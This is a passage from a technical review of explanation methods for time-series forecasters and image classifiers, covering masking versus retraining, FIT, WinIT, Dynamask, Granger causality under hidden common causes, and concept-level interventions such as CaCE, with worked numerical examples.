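The difference between the results of masking and retraining is easy to calculate when two inputs are exact copies, though this rarely happens in real series. Let x₁ and x₂ always be equal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is y = x₂ + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. The target model predicts y using only x₂, with a mean squared error of 1.

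Retraining without x₁ leaves the error at 1, and so does retraining without x₂, because the new predictor can use x₁ instead. Both error increases are therefore 0. An AME or CXPlain divides each increase by their total to get shares, which here means dividing zero by zero. Masking x₂ with zero raises the target model's error from 1 to 2, while masking x₁ has no effect, so masking assigns all the importance to x₂.

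Other ways of comparing predictors give further answers:

| Comparison | x₁ | x₂ | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the input | 0 | 0 | How much a good predictor needs the input when it has the other one |
| Mask the input with zero | 0 | 1 | How much this model relies on the input |
| Retrain with the input alone, against no inputs | 1 | 1 | How well the input predicts by itself |
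| Shapley values over retrained predictors | 0.5 | 0.5 | The input's portion of the value of the shared information |

All four rows are correct answers to their own questions, but only the masking row identifies the input that the model reads.

The first row can mislead someone who wants to simplify a model. Each input scores zero, but dropping both raises the error from 1 to 2. Scoring the two inputs as a group captures this increase, but the analyst must know which inputs to group.

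With a little noise added, the shares are defined but still uninformative. If x₂ equals x₁ plus noise with variance 0.01, retraining without x₂ raises the error to 1.01, and retraining without x₁ still has no effect. The shares are therefore 1 for x₂ and 0 for x₁. They depend entirely on an increase of 0.01, whereas removing both inputs raises the error by 1.01. Estimated on 1,000 test cases, the 0.01 increase has a standard error of about 0.006, so chance could easily change the shares.

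In the two-step process with noise, the right score for X₁ also depends on whether X₁ changes in the world or only in the model's input. Raising the real X₁ by 1 raises X₂ by 0.5 on average, which raises f₁'s forecast. Entering a higher X₁ into f₁ while leaving X₂ unchanged does not affect the forecast. A score of zero therefore describes the model correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that yesterday's river level has no effect on tomorrow's.

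### FIT

Masking with zero can produce series that would never occur, such as a heart rate that drops to zero for one hour. Three methods for time series try to remove inputs more realistically. The earliest is FIT (Feature Importance in Time), which Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) introduced in *What went wrong and when?*

FIT measures how well one new observation accounts for a change in the model's prediction. The score for a set of inputs S at time t is

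I(S, t) = KL(p(y | X to t) ‖ p(y | X to t−1)) − KL(p(y | X to t) ‖ p(y | X to t−1, S at t)).

Here p(y | X to t) is the model's predicted distribution given all series up to time t, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term measures how far the prediction moved when the latest values of all the series arrived. The second measures how far the prediction still is from the full one when only the latest values in S are known. To compute the second term, FIT trains a generator on the data to sample plausible values for the missing inputs, given the past and the values in S. It then averages the model's predictions over these samples.

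Suppose a model predicts a probability of 0.9 when x₂ is 1 and 0.1 when x₂ is 0. Before the new values arrive, x₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the prediction is 0.5. When x₂ turns out to be 1, the first term is 0.368. Knowing x₂ explains the whole change in the prediction, so x₂ scores 0.368. An unrelated input explains none of the change and scores 0.

Suppose x₁ agrees with x₂ in 90% of cases and the model ignores x₁. If x₁ is 1, the generator samples x₂ = 1 in 90% of its draws, which gives an average prediction of 0.82. The unexplained part is only 0.025, and x₁ scores 0.343, almost as much as the input that the model uses. This happens because the realistic generator uses x₁ to predict x₂. FIT therefore violates conditional separation, although the preprint lists it among the methods whose structure meets both requirements. The preprint also says that FIT hides the input it scores,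 but FIT reveals that input and hides the others.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on simulations where they knew which observations should count as important. They report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only if the few important observations rank near the top:

- In the Spike data, the label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one of three series. FIT had an AUPRC of 0.866, but an occlusion method that replaces each value with a random one from the same series did better, at 0.932.
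- In the State data, a hidden state determines which series affects the label. FIT had an AUPRC of 0.171, and the next best method had 0.041.

They also tested FIT on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records for about 40,000 patients. Removing the 50 highest-ranked observations for each patient lowered the model's AUROC by 0.133 using FIT's ranking and by 0.095 using the next-best method's. This test used only patients whose predicted risk changed sharply, which suits FIT because it was designed to explain changes. On a second task, predicting treatments, several other methods did better than FIT.

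### WinIT

FIT scores an observation only by its effect on the prediction at the same time step. Tonekaboni and colleagues left delayed effects for later work. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) tested such effects in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* by altering the Spike data so that the label changes two steps after the spike. FIT's AUPRC fell from 0.803 to 0.002.

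Their own method, WinIT, removes a stretch of one series instead of a single value. Let i(a, b) be the change in the prediction at time b when the values of a series from time a to time b are missing. The importance of the value at time a for that prediction is

I(a, b) = i(a, b) − i(a + 1, b).

If only the value at time a were removed, the model could partly recover it from later values. WinIT therefore removes the later values in both terms of its score, so the difference between the terms measures what the value at time a adds. A generator replaces the removed values with samples based on the past, and WinIT averages the scores over predictions within a chosen window.

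WinIT had an AUPRC of 0.996 on the delayed spikes. The window had to cover at least three steps, the current one and the two before it. On MIMIC-III, removing the top 5% of observations in WinIT's ranking lowered the model's AUROC by 0.098, compared with 0.066 for FIT's ranking.

Leung and colleagues also found that the rule for removing values affects such comparisons. One common rule replaces an important value, and everything after it in that series, with the last value before it. This removes more data for a method that flags early observations than for one that flags late ones. Other rules, such as stopping the replacement once the series has moved by one standard deviation, changed how gradient methods compared with occlusion methods and FIT. WinIT outperformed the other methods under all three rules they tried.

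WinIT's generator uses only the past, not the current values of other series. If two barometers agree and WinIT removes one reading, the generator may sample a replacement that is realistic for that barometer but contradicts the other.

### Dynamask

Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) presented in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, needs no generator. For each case it learns a mask with a number m between 0 and 1 for every series at every time step. One version replaces each value x with

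m·x + (1 − m)·μ,

where μ is the average of the same series over nearby time steps. If the values are 2, 5 and 2, their average is 3, so the middle value stays at 5 when m = 1, becomes 4 when m = 0.5 and becomes 3 when m = 0.

Training adjusts the mask to keep the model's prediction close to the original while preserving only a chosen fraction of the inputs. One penalty compares the sorted mask values with a list in which that fraction of entries are 1 and the rest are 0, which pushes each m towards 0 or 1. A second, optional penalty discourages abrupt changes in the mask from one time step to the next. The user can look for the smallest fraction of inputs that reproduces the prediction to a given accuracy.

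Averaging over nearby times removes sudden changes but leaves the level of a series. If a patient's temperature is 40 °C throughout, the average is also 40 °C, so replacing a reading with the average has no effect. Dynamask can therefore miss a constant high temperature even if the model's prediction depends on it.

In the first test, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a formula that adds the squares of a few of 50 series. Precision was almost perfect for every method. Dynamask's area under the recall curve was 0.58, while the other methods scored between 0.14 and 0.16. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, this area is the average score of the truly important inputs, so it favours masks close to 0 or 1. The formula gives large values more weight, so unequal scores may describe it more accurately than a nearly binary mask.

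Crabbé and van der Schaar also ran a version of the State experiment. Tonekaboni and colleagues had counted an observation as important only when the hidden state changed, but Crabbé and van der Schaar counted the relevant series at every step, since the label always depends on it. In their version, Dynamask had an AUPRC of 0.85, integrated gradients had 0.79, and FIT had at most 0.70. Integrated gradients had scored only 0.041 in the original experiment. The simulations were not identical, but the change in which observations counted as important probably explains most of the reversal.

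Leung and colleagues also found that the usual way of computing AUPRC can inflate the scores of nearly binary masks, because it interpolates between their many tied values. Without interpolation, Dynamask's AUPRC on their State data fell from 0.278 to 0.038, while the other methods' scores hardly changed.

### The edge that FIT and WinIT miss

The preprint tests these three methods on its two-step process and calls them the most promising starting point. The last row of the table gives the scores WinIT should have for a forecast made at step 2 if the generator is perfect and the measure i is the absolute change in the forecast.

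| Score for X₁ | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT, as reported | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT, as reported | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask, as reported | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| WinIT, calculated | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

FIT and WinIT both miss the true edge from X₁ under f₂. They correctly return zero for f₁ and f₃, but this is weak evidence in their favour because a method that always returned zero would also be correct in those cases.

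FIT gives X₁ a score of zero under f₂ because that score concerns the prediction at step 1, and f₂ uses X₁ in a forecast made at step 2. FIT also needs a predicted distribution, while the three models output single numbers. For this reason, Crabbé and van der Schaar left FIT out of their test with a formula.

WinIT's zeros are harder to explain, because it was designed to find delayed effects. For f₂, removing both values changes the forecast by 1.13 on average, and removing only X₂ changes it by 0.80, which leaves 0.33 for X₁. The reported zeros may come from the settings. For instance, with a window of one step, WinIT never compares X₁ with a later forecast.

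The calculated scores for f₁ and f₃ are above zero because when X₁ arrives, it changes the generator's prediction of X₂, and WinIT counts that change as part of the importance of X₁. Counting this change is reasonable if the question is when the information behind a forecast first became available, but it violates conditional separation.

Dynamask detects the edge under f₂, but only with a score of 0.01. The preprint counts this as correct, but counts the same score as a failure for TS-MULE under f₁. With a threshold of 0.05, TS-MULE would be right about f₁ and Dynamask wrong about f₂. Dynamask's budget would also produce a low score. If the mask can keep only one of the two inputs, it will usually keep X₂, which has the larger weight.

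Dynamask also fails the requirement of on-distribution evaluation. For X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 1, replacing X₁ with the average of the two gives the pair (1.5, 1), which never occurs in the noise-free data. This changes the output of f₃ from 1 to 1.125, while f₁ stays at 1.

As a remedy, the preprint proposes a table with a separate entry for every combination of input series, output series and time lag. The table records which outputs each input influences and at what lag, but it doesn't determine how to compute the entries. The preprint leaves open the problem of finding a method that meets both requirements.

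### Newer methods

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) modifies integrated gradients to remove inputs more realistically. Ordinary integrated gradients shrinks the whole series toward zero at once, which produces unrealistic inputs. TIMING keeps randomly chosen segments at their original values and shrinks only the rest, which keeps the inputs closer to the data. This would not change the result for f₃, because the gradient for X₁ is −0.25 everywhere, so X₁ gets the same average score of 0.20 as with ordinary integrated gradients.

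Jang and colleagues also criticise deletion tests that remove many inputs at once. If removing one input raises a probability by 0.2 and removing another lowers it by 0.2, removing both leaves it unchanged, although both matter. Their alternative removes inputs one at a time and adds up the sizes of the changes. On MIMIC-III, ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.342 and TIMING scored 0.366, each with a margin of 0.021. Three recent mask-based methods scored between 0.013 and 0.204. Like the deletion test, this measure can give an input a high score merely because removing it makes the series unrealistic.

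One of those three was an earlier form of TimeX++. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2026) presents a new version that trains one network to select a small part of the series and another to generate a complete series around it. Training keeps the generated series close to the real data and the model's prediction close to the original prediction. The method can also search for a counterfactual, a changed series that gets a different prediction, while penalising changes outside the selected part.

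Zheng and colleagues criticise Dynamask and similar methods for feeding the model unrealistic inputs. But a good generator again allows a correlated input to stand in for the one the model uses. If x₁ and x₂ are identical and the model uses only x₂, TimeX++ can select x₁ and let the generator reconstruct x₂ from it. The prediction stays the same, but the selected input is the wrong one. The counterfactual search could expose the error, because changing x₁ alone would not change the prediction.

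In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder instead of masking individual values. This network describes each series with a small number of learned patterns and then reconstructs it. They change the strength of one pattern, reconstruct the series, and see how the model's prediction changes. If two inputs always move together, one pattern can change both at once, so the method does not have to divide importance between them, but it also cannot identify which of the two the model uses.

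Oublal and colleagues prove that their method ranks the effects of two changes correctly if its approximation error is small enough. The acceptable error depends on the gap between the two effects, which a user with a real forecaster does not know in advance. If the effects are nearly equal, the guarantee requires an almost perfect approximation.

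## Hidden common causes and other assumptions about the data

An unrecorded common cause is harder to notice than two recorded inputs that carry the same information, because an analyst can see the correlation between recorded inputs. When an unrecorded common cause makes an input look like a cause of the target, a forecasting model will learn to rely on that input.

### A worked example

Let Z be a hidden series that reaches X after one step and Y after two:

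X(t) = Z(t−1) + u(t)

Y(t) = Z(t−2) + v(t)

Z, u and v are random noise with variance 1, independent of each other and across time steps. X has no effect on Y, but X(t−1) equals Z(t−2) + u(t−1), so it is a noisy measurement of Z(t−2) just before that value affects Y.

| Available information | Best forecast of Y(t) | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Past of Y | 0 | 2 |
| Past of Y and X | 0.5 X(t−1) | 1.5 |
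| Past of Y and Z | Z(t−2) | 1 |
| Past of Y, X and Z | Z(t−2) | 1 |

X Granger-causes Y when Z is missing from the data, but does not improve the forecast once Z is included. Without Z, the best forecaster predicts 0.5 X(t−1), and replacing X(t−1) with its mean raises the error by 0.5. A high importance score for X therefore correctly describes this forecaster's reliance on X, but it would be wrong to read it as an effect of X on Y. Observing X(t−1) = a shifts the expected value of Y(t) by 0.5a, but setting X(t−1) to a does not shift it.

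*A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (2019) reports simulations in which a hidden input created a false link between two series when it reached them at different times, but not when it reached both at once. The second result doesn't hold for every hidden input. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026) describes unrecorded breathing that drives both heart rate and blood pressure one step later, and notes that a false link may still appear. Breathing is rhythmic, so its past helps predict its next value. Suppose Z is a first-order autoregression with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between consecutive values, and X and Y each equal the previous value of Z plus independent noise of variance 1. The error variance for Y is then 1.60 when predicted from Y's past alone and 1.52 when X's past is added, because X's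 past provides a second noisy reading of Z. By symmetry, Y also appears to cause X.

Elvira distinguishes a hidden common cause from a hidden mediator. If A affects B and B affects C, but the data don't include B, a Granger test indicates a direct link from A to C. The link is causal, since changing A would change C, but it is indirect.

Granger later became more cautious about the name of his test, and in 1977 he suggested "temporally related" as a better term. Discussing the test's wider use in his Nobel lecture, he said that "many ridiculous papers appeared".

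### Why more data on X and Y would not help

Suppose all the noise in the worked example is Gaussian. Now take a second process without Z, in which X is noise with variance 2 and

Y(t) = 0.5 X(t−1) + e(t),

where e is independent noise with variance 1.5. In both processes X and Y have variance 2, X(t−1) and Y(t) have a covariance of 1, and every other covariance is zero. Since means and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution, X and Y have exactly the same distribution in both processes. Yet X affects Y only in the second. No analysis of the recorded values of X and Y can tell the two apart, however long the recording.

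This limits any method that works only with the recorded series. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) replaces Granger's comparison with pairs of independence tests, which are meant to reject links due to common causes or indirect paths. These tests may be informative when other series are recorded, but with X and Y alone their results are the same for both processes. Elvira also mentions tsFCI and LPCMCI, which can mark a link as possibly due to a hidden cause. That is correct in this example, but it doesn't show which process produced the data.

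*Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery* (2026) lists remedies that add data or assumptions. One is a proxy, a recorded variable that the hidden cause also affects. Suppose W(t) is Z(t) plus independent noise with variance 1. Adding W to the forecast reduces the error increase for X from 0.5 to 0.17. The increase does not fall to zero because W is also a noisy reading of Z. Proxy methods can correct for the remainder under further assumptions, such as that certain variables do not directly affect each other.

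Another remedy is to use state-space models, which describe the hidden series and the recordings separately. Elvira explains that many different hidden graphs can produce the same recordings, especially when there are fewer recorded series than hidden ones. The analyst then has to supply outside knowledge, for example that some links are physically impossible.

### Learning from changed conditions

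An experimenter could tell the two processes apart by setting X, because Y would respond in only one of them. Nobody can run such experiments on most economies or rivers, but their conditions sometimes change anyway. *InvarGC* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a method that uses these changes and does not require knowing which conditions changed or which influences they altered.

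The data come from N environments, which are separate recordings of the same series, such as a chemical plant in normal operation and under various faults. In its linear form, the model for environment k is

X(t+1) = (W₀ + Wₖ) X(t) + B Z(t) + noise.

Here X(t) lists the recorded series and Z(t) the hidden ones. W₀ contains the influences that all environments share, Wₖ the deviations in environment k, and B the effects of the hidden series. Training estimates W₀, Wₖ, B and the values of Z at each step by minimising the squared forecast error plus three penalties. The first shrinks the hidden values towards zero, the second can remove an influence from every environment at once, and the third can remove single deviations. A nonlinear version uses neural networks.

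A regression of Y on X in environment k estimates only a sum:

aₖ = w + Δₖ + γ,

where w is the direct influence of X, Δₖ is its change in environment k, and γ is the false contribution of the hidden cause. In the worked example w is 0 and γ is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues first claimed that the method identifies the whole graph if the interventions are diverse enough. A revised version, which renames the method GRACE, proves a narrower result for the linear case. Provided the second penalty has not already removed the influence, the method detects it under four conditions:

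- The false contribution γ is the same in every environment.
- Interventions change only influences that already exist.
- The influence changes in at least one environment but in fewer than half of them.
- Every change is larger than λN/(N − q), where λ is the strength of the penalty on deviations and q is the number of environments with a change.

Suppose that λ = 0.1 and three environments give coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The change of 0.4 exceeds the required 0.15, so the method finds an intervention in the third environment. Only an existing influence can change, so X must affect Y. The strength of that influence in the first two environments remains unknown, because any part of the 0.5 could come from the hidden cause. If all three coefficients were 0.5, the comparison could not show whether X affects Y, as the revised version acknowledges.

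The condition on γ is hard to justify in practice. If the variance of u rises from 1 to 3 in one environment of the worked example, γ falls there from 0.5 to 0.25. This change also exceeds 0.15, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that X affects Y. A theorem in the first version about recovering the hidden series even requires their distribution to differ between environments, which would usually change γ too.

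The table gives AUROC for finding the true graph.

| Data | Zhang and colleagues | Best other method | Linear Granger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.667 |
| Simulated, nonlinear | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.611 |
| Chemical plant, normal operation | 0.786 | 0.688 | 0.652 |
| Chemical plant, with faults | 0.812 | 0.750 | 0.622 |
| German rivers, one common source removed | 0.905 | 0.857 | 0.508 |
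| German rivers, flood | 0.779 | 0.775 | 0.701 |
| German rivers, dry period and flood | 0.783 | 0.780 | 0.712 |

The simulations had five recorded series, one hidden common cause and three environments, one of which had altered influences. This setup matched the method's assumptions, so the perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Each score is also probably based on a single small graph, because every score fits a graph with 7 true edges and 18 false ones. If so, the best competitor on the nonlinear data misordered only two of the 126 pairs of one true and one false edge.

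The plant data are a better test of whether changed conditions help. Adding the recordings with faults raised the method's AUROC by 0.027, but it raised the AUROC of eSRU, a recurrent network with no special treatment of interventions, by 0.085. The extra recordings evidently contain useful information, but the results do not show that Zhang's model is needed to extract it. In the river data, adding a dry period to the flood period made almost no difference. Rainfall is a likely hidden cause of the flow in neighbouring rivers, and it differs greatly between dry and wet periods, so γ probably did not stay constant.

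The method therefore needs recordings from several environments, which an ordinary Granger test does not, and something must alter the influence in question in at least one of them. The user must divide the data into environments but doesn't have to label the altered recordings. Zhang and colleagues also found that the method tends to miss mild interventions, and that false links remain if the user allows for too few hidden series.

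### Slow sampling and effects within one step

Slow sampling can distort the graph even when every relevant series is recorded. Elvira simulates a chain of five series in which each depends on its own last value, with a coefficient of 0.2, and on the last value of the series before it, with a coefficient of 0.6. Sampling such a chain at every second step squares the matrix of coefficients. The coefficient between neighbours drops to 2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a new coefficient of 0.6² = 0.36 appears between series two places apart. The indirect influence then looks direct, and stronger than the real direct influences.

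The best remedy is to sample faster. When that is impossible, analysts can test for "strong" Granger causality, which also includes current values. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) notes that strong causality persists under slower sampling but cannot generally distinguish directional influence from effects within the same time step.

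If the whole effect happens within one time step, the ordinary Granger test misses it. Suppose Y(t) = X(t) + v(t), where X and v are independent noise with variance 1. Past values of X then don't help predict Y. Geweke's measure of instantaneous feedback detects the relation. It is the logarithm of the product of the two error variances divided by the determinant of their covariance matrix, here ln(1 × 2 / 1) = 0.693. But the measure is symmetric, and Gaussian data would look the same if Y affected X instead. To determine the direction, the analyst needs faster measurements or knowledge of the mechanism.

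### Too few lags and noisy measurements

A recorded cause can act as a hidden one when a model includes too few lags. Suppose Y(t) = X(t−3) + e(t) and W(t) = X(t−1) + w(t), where X, e and w are independent white noise with variance 1. A model with two lags cannot use X(t−3), but it can use W(t−2), which is a noisy measurement of X(t−3). X therefore appears to have no influence on Y, while W appears to have some because including it lowers the error variance from 2 to 1.5, even though W does not affect Y. Adding a third lag corrects both mistakes. Analysts usually choose the number of lags using an information criterion, which balances fit against the number of coefficients, or the error on held-out data.

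Noisy measurements make this choice harder, because when the latest value is measured with noise, older values and other series can also improve the prediction. In one of Elvira's simulations, a regression with three lags gave 50 nonzero coefficients for a system with 9 direct influences, even with 200,000 time steps. A penalty on the coefficients reduced the number to 25, and a state-space method recovered the true graph.

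With short series, measurement noise mainly makes the Granger test miss real links. Elvira tested the five-series chain with 500 time steps and increasing measurement noise. At the highest noise level, the Granger test found only 38% of the true links, though 94% of the links it reported were real. GraphEM, a state-space method, found every true link, but only 31% of the links it reported were real. Its F1 score was lower than the Granger test's at every noise level (0.47 against 0.54 at the highest), partly because it used a fixed threshold that did not remove small false coefficients.

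### Drifting relations and weak forecasters

Forecasters usually assume that relations stay the same over time. Suppose that Y(t) = X(t−1) + e(t) in the first half of a recording and Y(t) = −X(t−1) + e(t) in the second, where X and e are independent noise with variance 1. A single linear regression for the whole recording has a coefficient of zero for X and an error variance of 2, while separate regressions for the two halves each have an error variance of 1. Analysts therefore often let the coefficients change over time or refit the model in a moving window, which leaves less data for each fit.

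The level of a series can also drift. According to Hendry and Teräsvirta, trends can evolve gradually or shift suddenly. The usual remedy is to analyse the changes from one time step to the next instead of the levels, but this does not correct for a changing relation between the series.

A forecaster can also be too simple to capture how Y depends on X. If X is standard normal and Y(t) = X(t−1)² + e(t), where e has variance 1, then X is uncorrelated with Y, and adding X to a linear forecaster does not improve its predictions. A network that learns the square lowers the error variance from 3 to 1. Using a more flexible forecaster can therefore help, but it overfits more easily.

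### When the target is a trained model

Hidden causes, slow sampling, effects within a single time step, missing lags and noisy measurements can all lead to wrong conclusions about causes in the world. They do not prevent a correct explanation of a trained model, because its forecasts depend only on its inputs.

Drift also affects explanations based on error, because error depends on the data as well as the model. For example, a model might learn from the first half of the drifting series to output X(t−1) as its prediction. In that half, masking X raises the model's error from 1 to 2. In the second half, the model's error is 5 without masking, and masking X lowers it to 2. The score for X changes from 1 to −3, although the model is the same and its gradient with respect to X(t−1) is still 1.

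Acting on an importance score can cause such a change. Suppose someone in the worked example starts to set X at random, with the same mean and variance as before. X then no longer carries information about Z, so the forecast 0.5 X(t−1) has an error variance of 2.5, and masking X reduces it to 2. The error increase for X therefore falls from 0.5, when X was only observed, to −0.5.

If a weak forecaster is the model being explained, a score of zero is correct for an input it ignores. But the scores can be wrong when a second, weaker network produces them, as can happen with CXPlain.

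## Intervention-based explanation of image models

Anyone who can run an image classifier can experiment on it by changing its input and running it again, and several methods define importance by such interventions. Their designers often present them as causal alternatives to explanations based on correlation, although CXPlain's masking is also an intervention. The larger difference is in what gets changed, since painting over the mouth in a photograph is a different intervention from altering the photograph so that the person no longer smiles.

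### A network as a structural causal model

A structural causal model gives every variable a function that computes it from its direct causes and some random noise. The intervention do(x = a) replaces the function for x with the constant a and leaves the other functions unchanged. A trained network already has the form of a structural causal model, because each unit computes its value from the units in the layer below. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) uses this model to define the importance of an input. It substitutes each layer's function into the next until only the inputs and the output remain.

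The network supplies every function except those that relate the inputs to each other. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the inputs do not cause each other, though hidden common causes may make them correlate. Setting one pixel then leaves the distribution of the other pixels unchanged. The average causal effect of setting input xᵢ to a is

ACE(xᵢ = a) = E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] − baseline,

where the baseline is the average of the first term over all values in the input's range. To compute the first term directly, one would set xᵢ to a in every case of a data set, run the network and average the outputs.

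The researchers contrast this with integrated gradients, using the function y = x₁x₂ and the starting point (2, 2). For the inputs (3, 5) and (3, 100), integrated gradients gives x₁ scores of about 3.5 and 51. They call the difference misleading because x₁ is 3 both times. If x₁ ranges from 0 to 4 and x₂ averages 10, the average causal effect of x₁ = 3 is (3 − 2) × 10 = 10 in both cases. But the unequal scores are justified, because raising x₁ from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output in the first case and 100 in the second. The average effect describes the general role of x₁ better than integrated gradients does, but it describes a single prediction less well.

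Running the whole data set for every value of every input takes a long time, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues use an approximation:

E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σ Hⱼₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ).

Here μ is the average input with xᵢ set to a, H contains the second derivatives of the network f at μ, and the sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The covariances come from the training data, except those involving xᵢ, which are zero. A polynomial fitted to the results for several values of a then gives the results for other values of a and the baseline. On a digit network with four hidden layers, a shortcut that avoids computing H in full cut the time per computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds.

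The approximation assumes a smooth function. If y = x₁ · max(0, x₂ − 1) and x₂ is standard normal, the true average is 0.083x₁, but the function and its second derivatives are zero near x₂ = 0, so x₁ appears to have no effect. Many networks use max(0, ·) as their activation function, including the one in the paper's first experiment, which classified irises by petal and sepal size.

In a second experiment, a recurrent network classified long sequences in which only the first three values mattered. The average causal effect gave these values importance scores of 0.48, 0.72 and 0, while integrated gradients gave them 0.51, 0.28 and 0.20. Replacing each value in turn with noise changed 1,956, 9 and 0 of a million predictions. The zero for the third value was therefore right for this network, but the test does not support ranking the second value above the first.

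A third network forecast flight data and fed each output back as the next input. Setting one input therefore changed later inputs, so the researchers ran the network forward to obtain new means and covariances. For a landing on a slippery runway, the scores for sideways acceleration agreed with the flight-recorder report. The report describes the flight, so this agreement does not by itself show that the scores explain the network correctly.

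The only experiment on images used a generator of handwritten digits. Setting the generator's variable for a digit raised the values of the pixels along that digit's strokes. Two other variables controlled rotation and size. The researchers left convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers of the time, for later work.

### Concepts inside the network

In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) looked inside convolutional networks for units that mean more to people than single pixels. They argued against setting the activations of hidden units directly, because this can produce combinations that no image could cause. Instead they inserted three or four autoencoders, each of which compresses a layer's activations into a code and reconstructs them. Training mainly penalises reconstructions that change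 the network's prediction, but also favours sparse, smooth codes. Each channel of the code is a map over the image and serves as a candidate concept.

The researchers then ran many images through the network, setting each map to zero with probability 0.1. They reduced every map to its average, sorted the averages into two levels and fitted a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph with a table of probabilities for each variable. Each layer's variables depend only on those of the previous layer.

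The effect of a concept value c on an output y is P(y | do(c)) − P(y), given what is known about the image apart from the concept's consequences. The expected effect averages this over the concept's possible values. Suppose a concept is present in half of all images, and the probability of "pedestrian" is 0.9 with it and 0.5 without it. With no information about the image, P(y) is 0.7, so the two effects are +0.2 and −0.2. The expected effect is then zero, even though switching the concept on raises the probability by 0.4. The measure must therefore be applied to a particular image. If the concept is known to be present in that image, its effect is +0.2.

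For a pedestrian classifier, the largest expected effect was 0.175. A map that seemed to follow a person's outline had an effect of 0.097, while one that seemed to mark feet had an effect of only 0.0007. Harradon and colleagues suggest that visible feet may matter little to the classifier. However, they identified the concepts by looking at images with similar maps. The effects also come from the fitted graph, and the paper does not compare them with effects in the network itself.

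### Changing a concept in the image

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, moved the intervention from the network to the scene. In their model, concepts such as objects and lighting cause the image, and the image causes the classifier's output. For a concept C that is present or absent,

CaCE = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)].

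If cars and bicycles often appear together, a bicycle classifier gives higher scores on average to images with cars, even if its scores depend only on the bicycles. The causal concept effect (CaCE) of cars is then zero, because adding or removing a car doesn't change the score.

Researchers who construct the images themselves can compute the causal concept effect (CaCE) exactly. For other images, Goyal and colleagues estimated it with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images, which they trained with the concept and the class as inputs. One version generates two images from the same random code, one with the concept and one without. The other encodes a real image, regenerates it with the concept switched, and compares the classifier's outputs for the real and generated images.

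The three tasks in the table are telling horizontal from vertical bars (the concept is the color red), bathrooms from showers (the concept is a pasted object), and women from men (the concept is blonde hair). The percentages show how often the concept occurred in each class. The observed difference is calculated like CaCE, but without the interventions.

| Task | Concept in each class | Reference value | Paired version | Photo version | Observed difference |
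|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Faces | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

In the first row, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones are horizontal. A perfect classifier that ignores colour would therefore show an observed difference of 0.2, close to the reported 0.21. The paired version came much closer to the reference values. The photo version, the only one that can explain a given photograph, was badly wrong on some of the bars. It did well on the faces, but the reference value there comes from StarGAN, another image generator, and is not exact.

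Editing a photograph can reveal how much a classifier relies on a feature. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier on faces where 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. Removing the glasses from one photograph lowered the probability of "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40. For a classifier trained on a 60–40 split, removing the glasses from another photograph lowered the probability only from 0.94 to 0.92.

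"Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)" compared CaCE with TCAV, which gave colour a score of 1.0 for a classifier that ignored it. TCAV measures the share of images in which a small step towards the concept, inside the network, raises the score of a class. Even tiny increases give a TCAV score of 1.0 if they occur in every image, so unlike CaCE, TCAV does not measure the size of an effect.

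### A smile and a mouth

Suppose a classifier detects smiles using only the eyes, and gives a smiling face a score of 0.9. Masking the mouth leaves the score at 0.9, so the mouth has an importance of 0. Making the person stop smiling changes the eyes as well as the mouth, and the score falls to 0.2, an effect of 0.7. Both results are correct, because masking tests whether the classifier uses the pixels of the mouth, while removing the smile tests whether it responds to smiles.

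More realistic masking would not remove the difference, which depends on whether the eyes change along with the mouth. Replacing the mouth with a natural-looking neutral one would still leave the eyes, and therefore the score, unchanged.

A concept's measured effect also depends on which other concepts are listed. Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can change while all the others stay fixed. If "narrowed eyes" is listed as a separate concept, changing the smile alone leaves the eyes unchanged, and the smile's effect drops to 0.

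Measuring error instead of output can also treat a correct response as a mistake. Suppose an intervention removes a person's smile and the model's score for "smiling" falls from 0.9 to 0.2. With the old label, "smiling", the log loss rises from 0.105 to 1.609, but with the corrected label it is only 0.223.

### Concept interventions in 2025 and 2026

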